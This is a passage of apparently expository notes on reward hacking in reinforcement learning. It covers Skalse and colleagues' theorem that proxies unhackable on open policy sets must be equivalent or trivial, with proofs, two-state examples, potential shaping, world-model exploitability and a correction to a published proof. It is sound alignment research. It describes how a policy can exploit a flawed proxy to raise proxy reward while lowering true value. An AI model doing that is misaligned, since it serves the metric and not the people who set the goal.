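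The matching stationary policy depends on where the agent starts. According to *2. The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning, a single stationary policy may not be able to reproduce a history-dependent policy's value from every starting state at once. This doesn't affect the argument here, because the starting distribution is part of the environment and both rewards share it.

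The two rewards also have to share the same transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the mixture argument to two models of the environment instead of two rewards, and the argument works unchanged for history-dependent policies. The repair for stationary policies fails because a stationary policy that matches the mixture's visit counts under one model generally won't match them under the other, so it may not have the mixture's value under both. This case, which the paper calls "considerably harder", is the reason for the proof by slopes.

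### A check in two states

In the two-state environment, π₀₀ and π₁₁ have true values of 0.5 and 3, so an even mixture of them has a true value of 1.75. The table compares the mixture's visit counts with those of the policy that averages their action probabilities, which chooses each action with probability 0.5 in both states.

| Policy | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
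| Even mixture of π₀₀ and π₁₁ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Fair coin in both states | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Both policies visit each state equally often, but the fair coin takes action 1 in state 0, which pays 3, twice as often.

To find the stationary policy that matches the mixture, divide each entry by the total for its state. The probability of action 1 is p = 0.25/1 = 0.25 in state 0 and q = 0.75/1 = 0.75 in state 1. Putting these into the formula for the true value gives

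(1 + 11·0.25 − 6·0.25·0.75) / (2 + 0.25 − 0.75) = 2.625/1.5 = 1.75,

as it should. The proxy values match as well, at 2.

Under the mixture, the agent changes state with probability one half at the first step and never after that, whereas under the stationary policy it changes state with probability one quarter at every step. The expected discounted number of changes is 0.5 under both policies, and the rewards depend only on discounted totals like this one.

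The same division turns the first mixture in the table of reversals into the stationary policy with p = 2/41 ≈ 0.049 and q = 0. This policy is nearly identical to (0.05, 0), the policy from the earlier reversal with π₀₁.

### What continuity does and what linearity does

Continuity guarantees that the matching weights exist. A quantity that moves from its lowest to its highest value without jumping passes through every value in between, including the value of π. But it may reach the same value more than once, or stay there for a while, and then the argument fails.

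The functions tanh and ReLU on the interval from −2 to 2 give an example with no reversal. Both are continuous, lowest at −2 and highest at 2. Suppose −1 plays the role of π. The only point where tanh matches its value at −1 is −1 itself, but ReLU matches its value at −1 everywhere from −2 to 0. If we choose −2 as the ReLU match, the point halfway between the two matches is −1.5. Tanh is lower at −1.5 than at −1, while ReLU is the same at both, so this pair is not a reversal. No other pair is either, because neither function ever decreases.

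A linear function that rises between the two ends of a path rises at the same rate all the way, so the flat stretch cannot occur. The function therefore takes each value only once, and the halfway mixture lies strictly on the required side under both rewards.

Values are linear in visit counts but not in action probabilities. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this as hidden convexity, meaning that the search for the best policy is generally non-convex in action probabilities but convex in visit counts. The two-state environment shows the problem with averaging action probabilities instead of visit counts. If π₁₁ has weight λ and π₀₀ has weight 1 − λ, averaging their action probabilities gives p = q = λ and a true value of (1 + 11λ − 6λ²)/2. This value rises from 0.5 at λ = 0 to about 3.02 at λ = 11/12, then falls to 3 at λ = 1. It changes continuously, but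 it overshoots its final value, so some values occur at two different weights.

A continuous path from the shared worst policy to the shared best one, along which both values always rise, would be enough for equivalence even without linearity. Linearity also makes one value a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, x and tanh(x) both rise everywhere, so they order all numbers identically, but neither is a multiple of the other plus a constant.

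The proof also requires a policy at whatever intermediate mixing weight it calls for. In the two-state environment, none of the four deterministic policies has the visit counts of a mixture of π₀₀ and π₁₀. This is why the proxy there can tie π₀₀ with π₀₁ without reversing the true reward's order for any two of those four policies.

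## Does it help to allow only some of the policies?

Training doesn't visit every policy. It usually ends at one with high proxy reward, often not far from where it started, so a designer might settle for a proxy that is unhackable among policies like these. The mixture proof doesn't settle whether such a proxy exists, because it needs the best policy, the worst policy and mixtures of the two, and a smaller set may lack them. Skalse and colleagues prove that under most restrictions of this kind, there is still no useful unhackable proxy.

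**Theorem 1.** In any environment of the kind described above, if a set of stationary policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it.

### Open sets of policies

With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy is a table of |S||A| action probabilities. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so one of them follows from the others, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, every small enough change to these free numbers gives another policy in the set.

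In the two-state environment, where each policy is a point (p, q) in a square, any disc inside the square without its rim is an open set. A corner, an edge or a diagonal contains no open set, because an arbitrarily small step from any of its points can leave it. The theorem requires only that the permitted set contain an open set. The rest of the permitted set can have any shape and may include isolated policies.

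Every policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability in every state. If one of the probabilities were 0, lowering it slightly would make it negative, and the result would not be a policy.

### From action probabilities to visit counts

The proof makes small changes to visit counts instead of action probabilities because values are linear in visit counts. Lemma 1 shows that some permitted policy still produces the table of visit counts after such a change.

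**Lemma 1.** If a set of policies is open, their visit counts form an open set in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and the map between policies and visit counts is continuous in both directions.

The proof begins by showing that two different policies in the set never have the same visit counts. Write d(s) for the expected discounted visits to state s. Then

F(π)[s, a] = d(s)·π(a | s).

Every state is reachable, and a policy in an open set takes every action with positive probability, so it visits every state and d(s) is positive. Dividing F(π)[s, a] by d(s), the sum of the entries for s, recovers π(a | s). This can fail outside open sets, because if a policy never reaches some state, changing its behaviour there changes the policy but not the visit counts.

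A table of visit counts has |S||A| entries and satisfies the conservation rule, which gives one linear equation for each state. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these the Bellman flow equations. Here, the flow space means the set of all tables that satisfy these equations, including tables with negative entries. If no equation follows from the others, each one removes a dimension, so the flow space has |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

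To check that none of them is redundant, multiply the equation for each state s by a number Φ(s) and add up the results. In the sum, the coefficient of f(s, a) is

Φ(s) − γ·Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)·Φ(s′).

If the equations were redundant, some Φ that is not zero everywhere would make all these coefficients zero. At the state s where Φ is largest in absolute size, Φ(s) would then have to equal γ times an average of values no larger than Φ(s) in absolute size, which is impossible because γ is below 1. Skalse and colleagues reach the same number of dimensions by counting the changes to a reward table that leave every policy's value unchanged.

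The last ingredient is invariance of domain, a theorem L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1912. It applies to continuous maps from an open set in n-dimensional space into n-dimensional space. If such a map never sends two points to the same place, its image is open and its inverse is continuous. The image may not be open if the map sends two points to the same place or if the target space has more dimensions. Squaring the numbers between −1 and 1 sends x and −x to the same place, and the image isn't open because it includes its endpoint 0. Bending a line segment into a curve in the plane keeps its points distinct, but the curve isn't open in the plane because it contains no disc.

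Policies and visit counts meet both conditions, which proves Lemma 1. Each has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. The map from policies to visit counts is continuous, and on an open set of policies it gives different policies different visit counts.

The proof doesn't need Brouwer's theorem, because the map from policies to visit counts has an explicit inverse. The visit counts of a policy in the open set are all positive, so they stay positive after a small change within the flow space. By the result about stationary policies in the mixture proof, dividing the new counts by their state totals gives a policy with exactly those counts. Division by positive totals is continuous, so this policy is close to the original one and therefore still in the set. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) states the underlying fact that, if every policy visits every state, the map to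 visit counts is one-to-one, and both it and its inverse are ratios of polynomials.

### The proof in three steps

Let π and π′ be two permitted policies with the same true value, and let f and f′ be their visit counts. We want to show that π and π′ also have the same proxy value.

**Step 1: shrink.** The policies π and π′ may lie far apart and outside the open set. Choose any policy inside the open set and call its visit counts f̂. Now go a small fraction t of the way from f̂ towards f, and the same fraction of the way from f̂ towards f′:

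g = f̂ + t(f − f̂) and g′ = f̂ + t(f′ − f̂).

By Lemma 1, permitted policies produce both g and g′ if t is small enough. Since g − g′ = t(f − f′), g and g′ tie under a given reward exactly when f and f′ do.

**Step 2. The two rewards have the same level plane through g.** The true level plane through g is the set of tables in the flow space with the same true value as g. It is flat and has one dimension fewer than the flow space. The proxy also has a level plane through g. If the two planes were different, they would cross at g and divide the space around it into four wedges. In two of the wedges, one reward would be higher than at g and the other lower. Permitted policies produce every table close enough to g, including some in those two wedges, so there would be a reversal. The two rewards are unhackable, so the planes must coincide.

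**Step 3.** Since g and g′ have the same true value, g′ lies on the true level plane through g. This plane is also the proxy level plane through g, so g and g′ have the same proxy value. By linearity, f and f′ also have the same proxy value as each other.

Every tie under the true reward is therefore a tie under the proxy, and the same argument with the rewards exchanged shows that every tie under the proxy is a tie under the true reward. If π′ has a higher true value than π, the two cannot tie under the proxy, and π′ cannot have the lower proxy value because that would be a reversal. So π′ has a higher proxy value too, and the rewards are equivalent on the permitted set.

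The proof assumes that each reward has a level plane near g, which is true unless the reward is constant there. Only a trivial reward can be constant there, because a linear function that is constant on an open part of the flow space is constant on all of it.

### A direction that always produces a reversal

The wedges show that a reversal exists, but not how to find one. A formula for the direction shows how to find one and also shortens the proof.

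We can split each reward table into two parts, one in the flow space and one perpendicular to it. The difference between two policies' visit counts always lies in the flow space, so the perpendicular part adds the same amount to every policy's value. Only the part in the flow space affects how policies compare, and it is nonzero for a non-trivial reward. We scale this part to length 1 and call the result u for the true reward and w for the proxy.

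Now change the visit counts by a small positive multiple of w − u. The true value changes by a positive multiple of

u·(w − u) = u·w − 1,

and the proxy value by a positive multiple of

w·(w − u) = 1 − u·w.

The dot product of two unit vectors is 1 if they are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so this step raises the proxy value and lowers the true value unless u and w are equal. The formula also covers rewards that point in opposite directions, which have the same level plane but rank its two sides in opposite order.

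If u and w are equal, the rewards are equivalent. For any two policies, the differences in true value and in proxy value are both positive multiples of u·(f − f′), so they always have the same sign. This argument doesn't depend on the shrinking in step 1 or the return in step 3.

In the two-state environment, the vectors are as follows.

| Vector | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
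| u (true reward) | −0.802 | 0.535 | 0.267 | 0 |
| w (proxy) | −0.730 | 0.548 | 0.365 | −0.183 |
| w − u | 0.071 | 0.013 | 0.098 | −0.183 |

The largest entries of w − u shift visits from staying in state 1 to leaving it, which the proxy rewards too much. The policy that flips a fair coin in both states has visit counts that are all 0.5. Adding one tenth of w − u to these counts and dividing by the state totals gives the policy with p ≈ 0.497 and q ≈ 0.486. This change raises the proxy value from 3 to 3.005 and lowers the true value from 2.5 to 2.495. An agent that had to keep both probabilities between 0.48 and 0.52 could still make it.

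The same calculation shows that if a non-trivial proxy is unhackable in even a tiny neighbourhood of one policy, it must rank all stationary policies correctly, including ones the agent may never use. This is because the vectors u and w don't depend on which policies are permitted.

### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to two restrictions that a designer might hope would help. The first allows only policies whose value is within some ε > 0 of the best, on the grounds that a good learning algorithm won't end up with a bad policy. The second allows only policies that, in every state, take some action with probability at least δ, where δ < 1. This suits an agent that acts almost deterministically but explores a little.

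Both sets contain open sets. For the near-optimal set, we can mix a little randomness into an optimal policy so that every action has positive probability. Value changes continuously with the action probabilities, so if the added randomness is small enough, the new policy and all policies sufficiently close to it have values within ε of the optimum.

One pair of policies in the two-state environment illustrates both cases.

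| Policy (p, q) | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0) | 4.973 | 3.977 |
| (1, 0.03) | 4.960 | 3.980 |

The highest possible proxy value is 5, so both policies are within 0.05 of it. In each state, both also take one of the actions with probability at least 0.97. Yet the first policy has the higher proxy value and the second has the higher true value, though their true values differ by only 0.003.

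The theorem doesn't cover the extreme cases, ε = 0 and δ = 1. With ε = 0, only the policies that are optimal for the proxy remain. They all have the same proxy value, so no two of them can form a reversal, though their true values may be low. With δ = 1, only the deterministic policies remain, and this finite set contains no open set.

### A slip in the published proof

The published argument for nearly deterministic policies has an error in one condition. The argument starts from a deterministic policy π and builds a noisy version that takes π's action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks uniformly among all actions. According to the paper, this noisy policy is the centre of an open ball of permitted policies if δ < ε < 1.

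But a larger ε means more noise, so the condition points the wrong way. The uniform choice sometimes picks π's action too, which makes the total probability of that action

1 − ε + ε/|A|.

With two actions, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.95, this is 0.525, below the required 0.9. With two actions and δ at least 2/3, no ε that satisfies the printed condition works.

The noise ε must instead be positive and small enough that 1 − ε + ε/|A| exceeds δ. With two actions and δ = 0.9, ε must be below 0.2. The condition δ < 1 − ε < 1 would also be enough, and may be what was intended. A suitable ε exists for every δ below 1, so the result itself is correct.

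### Staying close to a reference policy

A third restriction keeps the agent close to a base policy that the designer already trusts. Joar Skalse's online summary of *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* lists policies "sufficiently close to a given base policy" among the sets that the theorem covers. If the base policy tries every action, all policies close enough to it form an open set. If it doesn't, adding a little noise to it gives a nearby policy that does.

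Designers often use a penalty instead of a strict limit. They subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and then maximise what is left. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators known as diffusion models, works out what this does to errors in the proxy. The best policy under the penalty produces an output x with probability proportional to

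(probability of x under the reference) × exp(proxy reward of x / β).

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities after training depends only on their proxy rewards and β. If the proxy gives the worse output a reward 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, the trained model produces it e², or about 7.4, times as often as the better one. A larger β shrinks the imbalance but doesn't reverse it.

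### Forbidden actions and shared choices

The theorem's conclusion still holds if an action is forbidden outright. The proof doesn't apply directly, because the policies that never take some action in some state contain no open set. Any small increase in that action's probability leads out of the set. But one can delete the forbidden action from the description of the environment, along with any states that the agent can no longer reach. The proof then works in the smaller environment, even if some states have fewer actions than others. The restriction does help in that the proxy's reward for the forbidden action no longer matters, but the proxy must still rank the remaining policies exactly.

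Deletion doesn't work for rules that link the agent's choices in different states. For example, an agent that can't tell its states apart must use the same action probabilities in all of them. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that the visit counts of such a "blind controller" with two actions form a curve. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply.

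Reversals can still occur when only some policies are allowed. In the two-state environment, a blind agent has p = q. Its true value is highest at p = 11/12, and its proxy value is highest at p = 3/4. Moving from 11/12 to 3/4 raises the proxy value from 3.14 to 3.25 and lowers the true value from 3.02 to 2.94.

### A proof from slopes

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) proves Theorem 1 using action probabilities instead of comparing level planes in a shared space of visit counts. Values are not linear in these probabilities, but they are still ratios of polynomials.

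The value V(s) of starting in state s equals the expected reward at the first step plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation for each state, with the action probabilities in the coefficients. Cramer's rule, a formula for solving linear equations, expresses each V(s) as one determinant divided by another. A determinant is a polynomial in its entries, so each V(s) is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the denominator is never zero when γ is below 1. In the two-state environment, the determinant in the denominator is (2 + p − q)/4, which is why the value formulas have 2 + p − q in their denominators. Müller and Montúfar had already proved a more general version of this result for agents that see their state only partially.

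Ratios of polynomials are differentiable wherever the denominator isn't zero. If such a function is also zero throughout some open set of policies, it is zero for all policies that give every action a positive probability. This lets the proof extend a fact about a small set of permitted policies to a much larger set.

The gradient of a value at any policy lists the value's slopes with respect to the free action probabilities and points in the direction of steepest increase. We compare the gradients of the two values, J₁ and J₂, across the open set.

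Suppose that at some policy the gradients of J₁ and J₂ are both nonzero and point in different directions. Let u and w be these gradients scaled to length 1. Then, as in the linear proof, a short enough step along w − u lowers J₁ and raises J₂, which is a reversal.

The only other possibility is that the gradients are positively proportional wherever neither is zero. The paper shows in four stages that the values are then equivalent.

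1. **The gradients are parallel everywhere.** The quantity |∇J₁|²|∇J₂|² − (∇J₁·∇J₂)², where ∇ denotes the gradient, is zero exactly when the gradients are parallel or one of them is zero. It is a ratio of polynomials and is zero on the open set, so it is zero for every policy that tries every action.
2. **They never vanish and never become opposed.** A policy that tries every action can change its visit counts slightly in any direction within the flow space. If the reward is non-trivial, at least one of these changes alters the value, so the gradient isn't zero. The ratio between the two gradients therefore varies continuously without passing through zero, and it stays positive everywhere.
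3. **Ties match.** Take two policies that tie under J₁. In visit counts, the policies with that J₁ value form a flat slice of a convex set, so a path within the slice connects the two. Along the path J₁ stays constant, so each step is perpendicular to the gradient of J₁. It is then also perpendicular to the gradient of J₂, and J₂ stays constant too.
4. **The order matches.** Because ties match, J₂ depends only on J₁, and it rises with J₁ because the ratio is positive. Policies that leave out some actions are limits of policies that try them all, and continuity extends the result to them.

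If every permitted policy belongs to the open set, a shorter argument works. Suppose π and π′ tie under J₁ but π is better under J₂. The gradient of J₁ at π isn't zero, so some tiny change to π makes it worse than π′ under J₁ while keeping it better under J₂. J₁ and J₂ then rank the two policies in opposite orders. The longer argument is needed when the permitted set also includes policies outside its open part.

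### Errors in the model of the environment

The proof by slopes is longer than the linear proof, but it also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate world model, which the linear proof can't. A world model is a learned simulation of how the environment responds to actions, and it may give the wrong transition probabilities even if the reward is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitable transition models the same way as hackable rewards, except that the transition probabilities differ and the reward stays fixed.

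For example, we can change the two-state environment slightly. The reward table is still the true one, but the agent has learned a model in which action 1 in state 1 fails a fifth of the time and leads to state 0. In reality, that action always leads to state 1. The model is correct about everything else.

| Policy (p, q) | Value in reality | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), which is π₀₁ | 1 | 0.833 |
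| (0.08, 0) | 0.904 | 0.904 |

The model gives the exact value of the second policy, which never takes action 1 in state 1. It underestimates the value of π₀₁, which depends on that action to stay in state 1. An agent that trusted the model would therefore switch from π₀₁ to the second policy, expecting a gain, but its real value would fall by almost a tenth.

Like the mixture proof for stationary policies, the linear proof fails here because a policy has different visit counts under the two models. The value in the learned model is linear in the learned model's visit counts but generally not in the real ones. The value's level sets in the space of real visit counts can therefore be curved, so comparing flat planes no longer works. Value is also linear in the reward table but not in the transition probabilities, because an error in one transition affects how often the agent reaches every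 later state.

The proof by slopes avoids this problem because the action probabilities are the same under both models, and both values are ratios of polynomials in those probabilities. Its second and third stages use visit counts, but for one model at a time. They only require each value to be linear in its own model's visit counts, which is always true.

The result is a counterpart of Theorem 1. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result applies to the set of all stationary policies, to those within ε of the best, and to nearly deterministic ones. Unlike two equivalent rewards, two equivalent models need not have linearly related values. The ratio between the gradients of J₁ and J₂ may vary from one policy to another, so J₂ may rise with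 J₁ along a curve.

Developers usually judge world models by how accurately they predict or how well agents trained in them perform. Accurate prediction doesn't rule out a reversal, because the result covers any error that changes the policy ordering, however small, as long as neither model is trivial.

The relation between hacking and exploitation runs in only one direction. If a wrong model reverses the order of two policies, some wrong reward in the real environment reverses it too. One such reward is the table of real visit counts for the policy that ranks higher under the model, minus the same table for the other policy. Under this reward, the first policy's value exceeds the other's by the sum of the squared differences between their counts, which is positive.

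The converse fails because changing the reward can reorder policies in ways that no error in the transition probabilities can. Suppose a reward function gives 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, so "always take action 1" ranks above "always take action 2". Swapping the two rewards reverses this order. No error in the transition probabilities can reverse it, because each policy gets the same reward at every step, whichever states it visits.

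## Which proxies pass the test?

By the theorem, a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward or trivial. Both properties are defined by the values of all policies, so the definitions don't show which reward tables have them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives the missing condition on the table. The paper studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, which requires knowing which reward functions count as the same.

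**Theorem.** Two rewards give the same policy ordering if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution among next states turns one into the other.

### Three changes that keep the ordering

Rewards here may depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state s and action a.

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number c. This also multiplies every policy's value by c, so the policies stay in the same order.

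**Redistribution** changes the rewards for the next states that can follow an action, but keeps their expectation fixed. Suppose an action leads to state A with probability 1/4 and to state B with probability 3/4. Raising the reward for landing in A by 3 and lowering the reward for landing in B by 1 leaves the expected reward unchanged. Values depend only on expected rewards, so no policy's value changes. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a transition that never happens. A reward table with one entry per state and action stays the same under redistribution, because each entry is already an average over next states.

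**Potential shaping**, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, is the least obvious of the three. The designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every transition from s to s′. This can change every entry in the table. However, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain, the added terms cancel along any path the agent takes. If the path visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, their discounted sum is

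[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, the expected potential of the starting state. The term "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move an object through certain force fields depends only on the end points.

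Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

### Shaping in the two-state environment

In the two-state environment, let Φ(0) = 1 and Φ(1) = −1. The discount factor is 0.5, so the shaping term for staying in state 0 is 0.5·1 − 1 = −0.5, and the term for moving from state 0 to state 1 is 0.5·(−1) − 1 = −1.5. The table gives all four terms, the true reward with them added, and the hackable proxy from the earlier example.

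| Reward | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Values of π₀₀, π₀₁, π₁₁, π₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 1, 3, 4 |
| Shaping term alone | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Shaped reward | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 3, 4 |
| Hackable proxy | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 3, 5 |

Every policy, including every stochastic one, has exactly the same value under the shaped reward as under the true reward, even though the shaped reward is largest for leaving state 1 and the true reward is largest for leaving state 0. The values are equal because the agent is equally likely to start in either state and the two states' potentials cancel.

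The shaping term alone is a trivial reward that isn't constant. Under it, the discounted return from state 0 is −1 whatever the agent does. Staying gives a reward of −0.5 and keeps the agent in state 0, so the return is −0.5 + 0.5·(−1) = −1. Leaving gives a reward of −1.5 and takes the agent to state 1, where the return is 1, so the total is −1.5 + 0.5·1 = −1. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate write that non-constant trivial rewards always exist. This is true of any environment with at least two states, but in an environment with a single state, only constant rewards are trivial.

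The table also shows that a proxy can be unhackable even if its entries are further from the true ones than those of a hackable proxy. The shaped reward is unhackable although it differs from the true reward in all four entries, by up to 1.5, while the hackable proxy differs in only one entry, by 1. In a more extreme example from Skalse and Abate, the rewards εR and −εR are almost identical as tables when ε is tiny, but for any non-trivial R they rank all policies in opposite orders.

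### Why no other change works

The mixture proof showed that if two non-trivial rewards are equivalent, their values satisfy J₂(π) = c·J₁(π) + k for every policy, with c positive. Every policy then has value k under the reward R₂ − cR₁, so that reward is trivial. Every equivalent proxy is therefore a positive multiple of the true reward plus a trivial reward. It remains to show that every trivial reward is a shaping term, once we average over next states.

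Skalse and Abate do this by counting dimensions. A reward is trivial if its dot product with the difference between any two policies' visit counts is zero. These differences span |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, as the proof of Theorem 1 established, and a reward table has |S||A| entries. That leaves

|S||A| − |S|(|A| − 1) = |S|

dimensions for the trivial rewards. Shaping terms are all trivial, and they also fill |S| dimensions, one for each state's potential, because no choice of potentials except zero everywhere produces a table of zeros. The space of shaping terms lies inside the space of trivial rewards and has the same dimension, so the two are the same space.

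### Checking a proxy by hand

To compare two rewards, it helps to remove the shaping from both first. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give a way to do so. Pick any reference policy, and let V(s) be the value of starting in state s and following that policy. Then replace each entry R(s, a) with

R(s, a) + γ·(expected V of the next state) − V(s).

This is potential shaping with V as the potential, so it keeps the ordering. The new entry is what the agent gains by taking action a once in state s and following the reference policy from then on. Two rewards that differ only by shaping give the same table of gains. A reward is trivial exactly when all its gains are zero, and two non-trivial rewards are equivalent exactly when one table of gains is a positive multiple of the other.

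Take π₀₀, which always chooses action 0, as the reference policy. The gains for action 0 are then all zero, and two numbers remain.

| Reward | Gain from action 1 in state 0 | Gain from action 1 in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Shaped reward | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Shaping term alone | 0 | 0 |
| Hackable proxy | 4 | 0 |

Under the true reward, taking action 1 once in state 0 gives a reward of 3 and leads to state 1, which has value 1 under π₀₀. With a discount factor of 0.5, the total is 3 + 0.5·1 = 3.5, compared with 0 for staying. A proxy equivalent to the true reward must keep the 7 to 1 ratio between the two gains, and the hackable proxy doesn't.

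This check needs exact values, which are available only in small environments. In large ones, the gains have to be estimated from samples. *STARC* defines a distance between rewards that is zero when they order policies the same way. In its experiments with Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.90 instead of 0. For a reward with a second, wrong target added, it was about 1.26. The estimates put the proxies in the expected order, but a designer could not have concluded from 0.90 that the shaped copy was exactly right.

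### How rare are unhackable proxies?

If R is a non-trivial true reward, the unhackable proxies are exactly the tables of the form

cR + T, where c ≥ 0 and T is trivial.

Every unhackable proxy is cR plus a trivial reward, with c ≥ 0. It is equivalent to R if c is positive and trivial if c = 0. The trivial rewards have |S| dimensions and c adds one, so the unhackable proxies fill half of a space with |S| + 1 dimensions. The space of all reward tables has |S||A| dimensions, which is more than |S| + 1 when |S|(|A| − 1) is at least 2. In that case there are infinitely many unhackable proxies, but they take up no volume, like a half-plane in three-dimensional space. A proxy drawn at random from any continuous distribution over reward tables is therefore hackable with probability 1.

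In the two-state environment, the unhackable proxies fill three dimensions out of four. The entries of such a proxy must satisfy

2R(0, 0) + R(0, 1) + 4R(1, 0) = 7R(1, 1),

and R(1, 1) must be at least the average of R(0, 0) and R(1, 0), which excludes tables that reverse the true ordering. A designer who correctly writes 0, 3 and 1 for three of the entries has no freedom left in R(1, 0). It must be exactly 1. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the table has 400 entries and the unhackable proxies fill 101 dimensions, so a proxy has to satisfy 299 independent equations at once.

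The one exception is an environment with one state and two actions, where |S| + 1 and |S||A| are both 2. There is only one gap between rewards, so a proxy cannot get the relative sizes of gaps wrong. It is equivalent to the true reward whenever it gives the better action the higher reward, so half of all directions in the space of reward tables pass the test.

A proxy can match the true reward on the best behaviour much more easily than on the whole ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate count (2^|A| − 1)^|S| ways to assign a set of optimal actions to each state. The two-state environment has nine, and the hackable proxy has the same optimal actions as the true reward. But there are infinitely many policy orderings, one for each direction in which the pair of gains can point, plus the trivial one.

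Designers don't draw their proxies at random, and someone who knows the true reward can copy it exactly or shape it. The probability-1 result applies better to a reward function estimated from data, where many entries have small errors and nothing makes those errors satisfy the required equations.

### What a designer may change

A designer can change the units of the reward and when the agent receives it. Shaping is popular for changing the timing, since an agent often learns faster if it receives some of the reward for reaching a goal before it gets there.

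The hackable proxy can be read as a flawed version of this. It adds a bonus of 1 for leaving state 1 but subtracts nothing elsewhere. The potentials Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = −1 give the same bonus safely. They also subtract 0.5 for moving from state 0 to state 1 and add 0.5 for each step spent staying in state 1. The resulting rewards are 0 and 2.5 in state 0, and 2 and 1.5 in state 1. These changes add exactly 0.5 to every policy's value, so an agent gains nothing by going back and forth to collect the bonus.

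A designer can't simplify the true reward. Leaving out a minor consideration, rounding two similar rewards to the same number or ignoring differences among bad outcomes changes the gains. Unless the gains all change in the same proportion, the proxy becomes hackable or trivial.

### When the environment changes

The theorem compares rewards in a fixed environment, and the three operations differ in how far they remain safe when the environment changes. Scaling is always safe. Shaping is safe for every transition function and every starting distribution, because the shaping terms cancel along a path however likely that path is. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that shaping is the only term one can add to every reward function without changing the optimal policies under any transition function. Jenner and colleagues showed that this remains true when the designer already knows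 that some transitions are impossible, as long as the agent could still control which of the remaining next states it reaches.

Shaping depends on the discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an agent that can reach a final state directly or through an intermediate one. Suppose the designer assumes γ = 0.9 and gives the intermediate state a potential of 100. Entering that state then adds 90 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 100, and these cancel at γ = 0.9. If the agent discounts by 0.8 instead, the detour gains 90 − 80 = 10, which may be enough to make it the better route. The error grows without limit as the potential increases.

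Redistribution depends on particular transition probabilities, and changing them can be disastrous. The same paper describes a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other three actions slip in the same way. The following two rewards fit this example, with signs reversed for moves to the left and no reward for moves straight up or down.

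| Reward | Straight right | Diagonally right | Average for trying to move right on the slippery grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | −1 | 2 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, the two rewards are equivalent because every action has the same expected reward under both. If the grid is not slippery, moving right always means moving straight right, which earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. The two rewards then rank all policies in opposite orders.

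Shaping can have the same problem if the designer stores the shaping term in a table with one entry per state and action. When transitions are random, each entry can include only the average of γΦ(s′) over the possible next states, and that average is correct only for the transition probabilities used to compute it. To keep the guarantee in other environments, the designer has to compute the shaping term from the state the agent actually reaches.

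## When do useful unhackable proxies exist?

Theorem 1 rules out useful unhackable proxies on any set of policies that contains an open set, so it doesn't apply to finite sets, which contain no open set. The most important finite set is the set of deterministic policies, which has |A|^|S| members, one for each way of assigning an action to every state. On almost every finite set, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

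### From a reward to its negative

**Theorem 2 (corrected).** In any environment, if the visit counts of a finite set of policies do not all lie on one line, then for every reward R₁ there is a non-trivial reward R₂ such that R₁ and R₂ are unhackable but not equivalent on that set.

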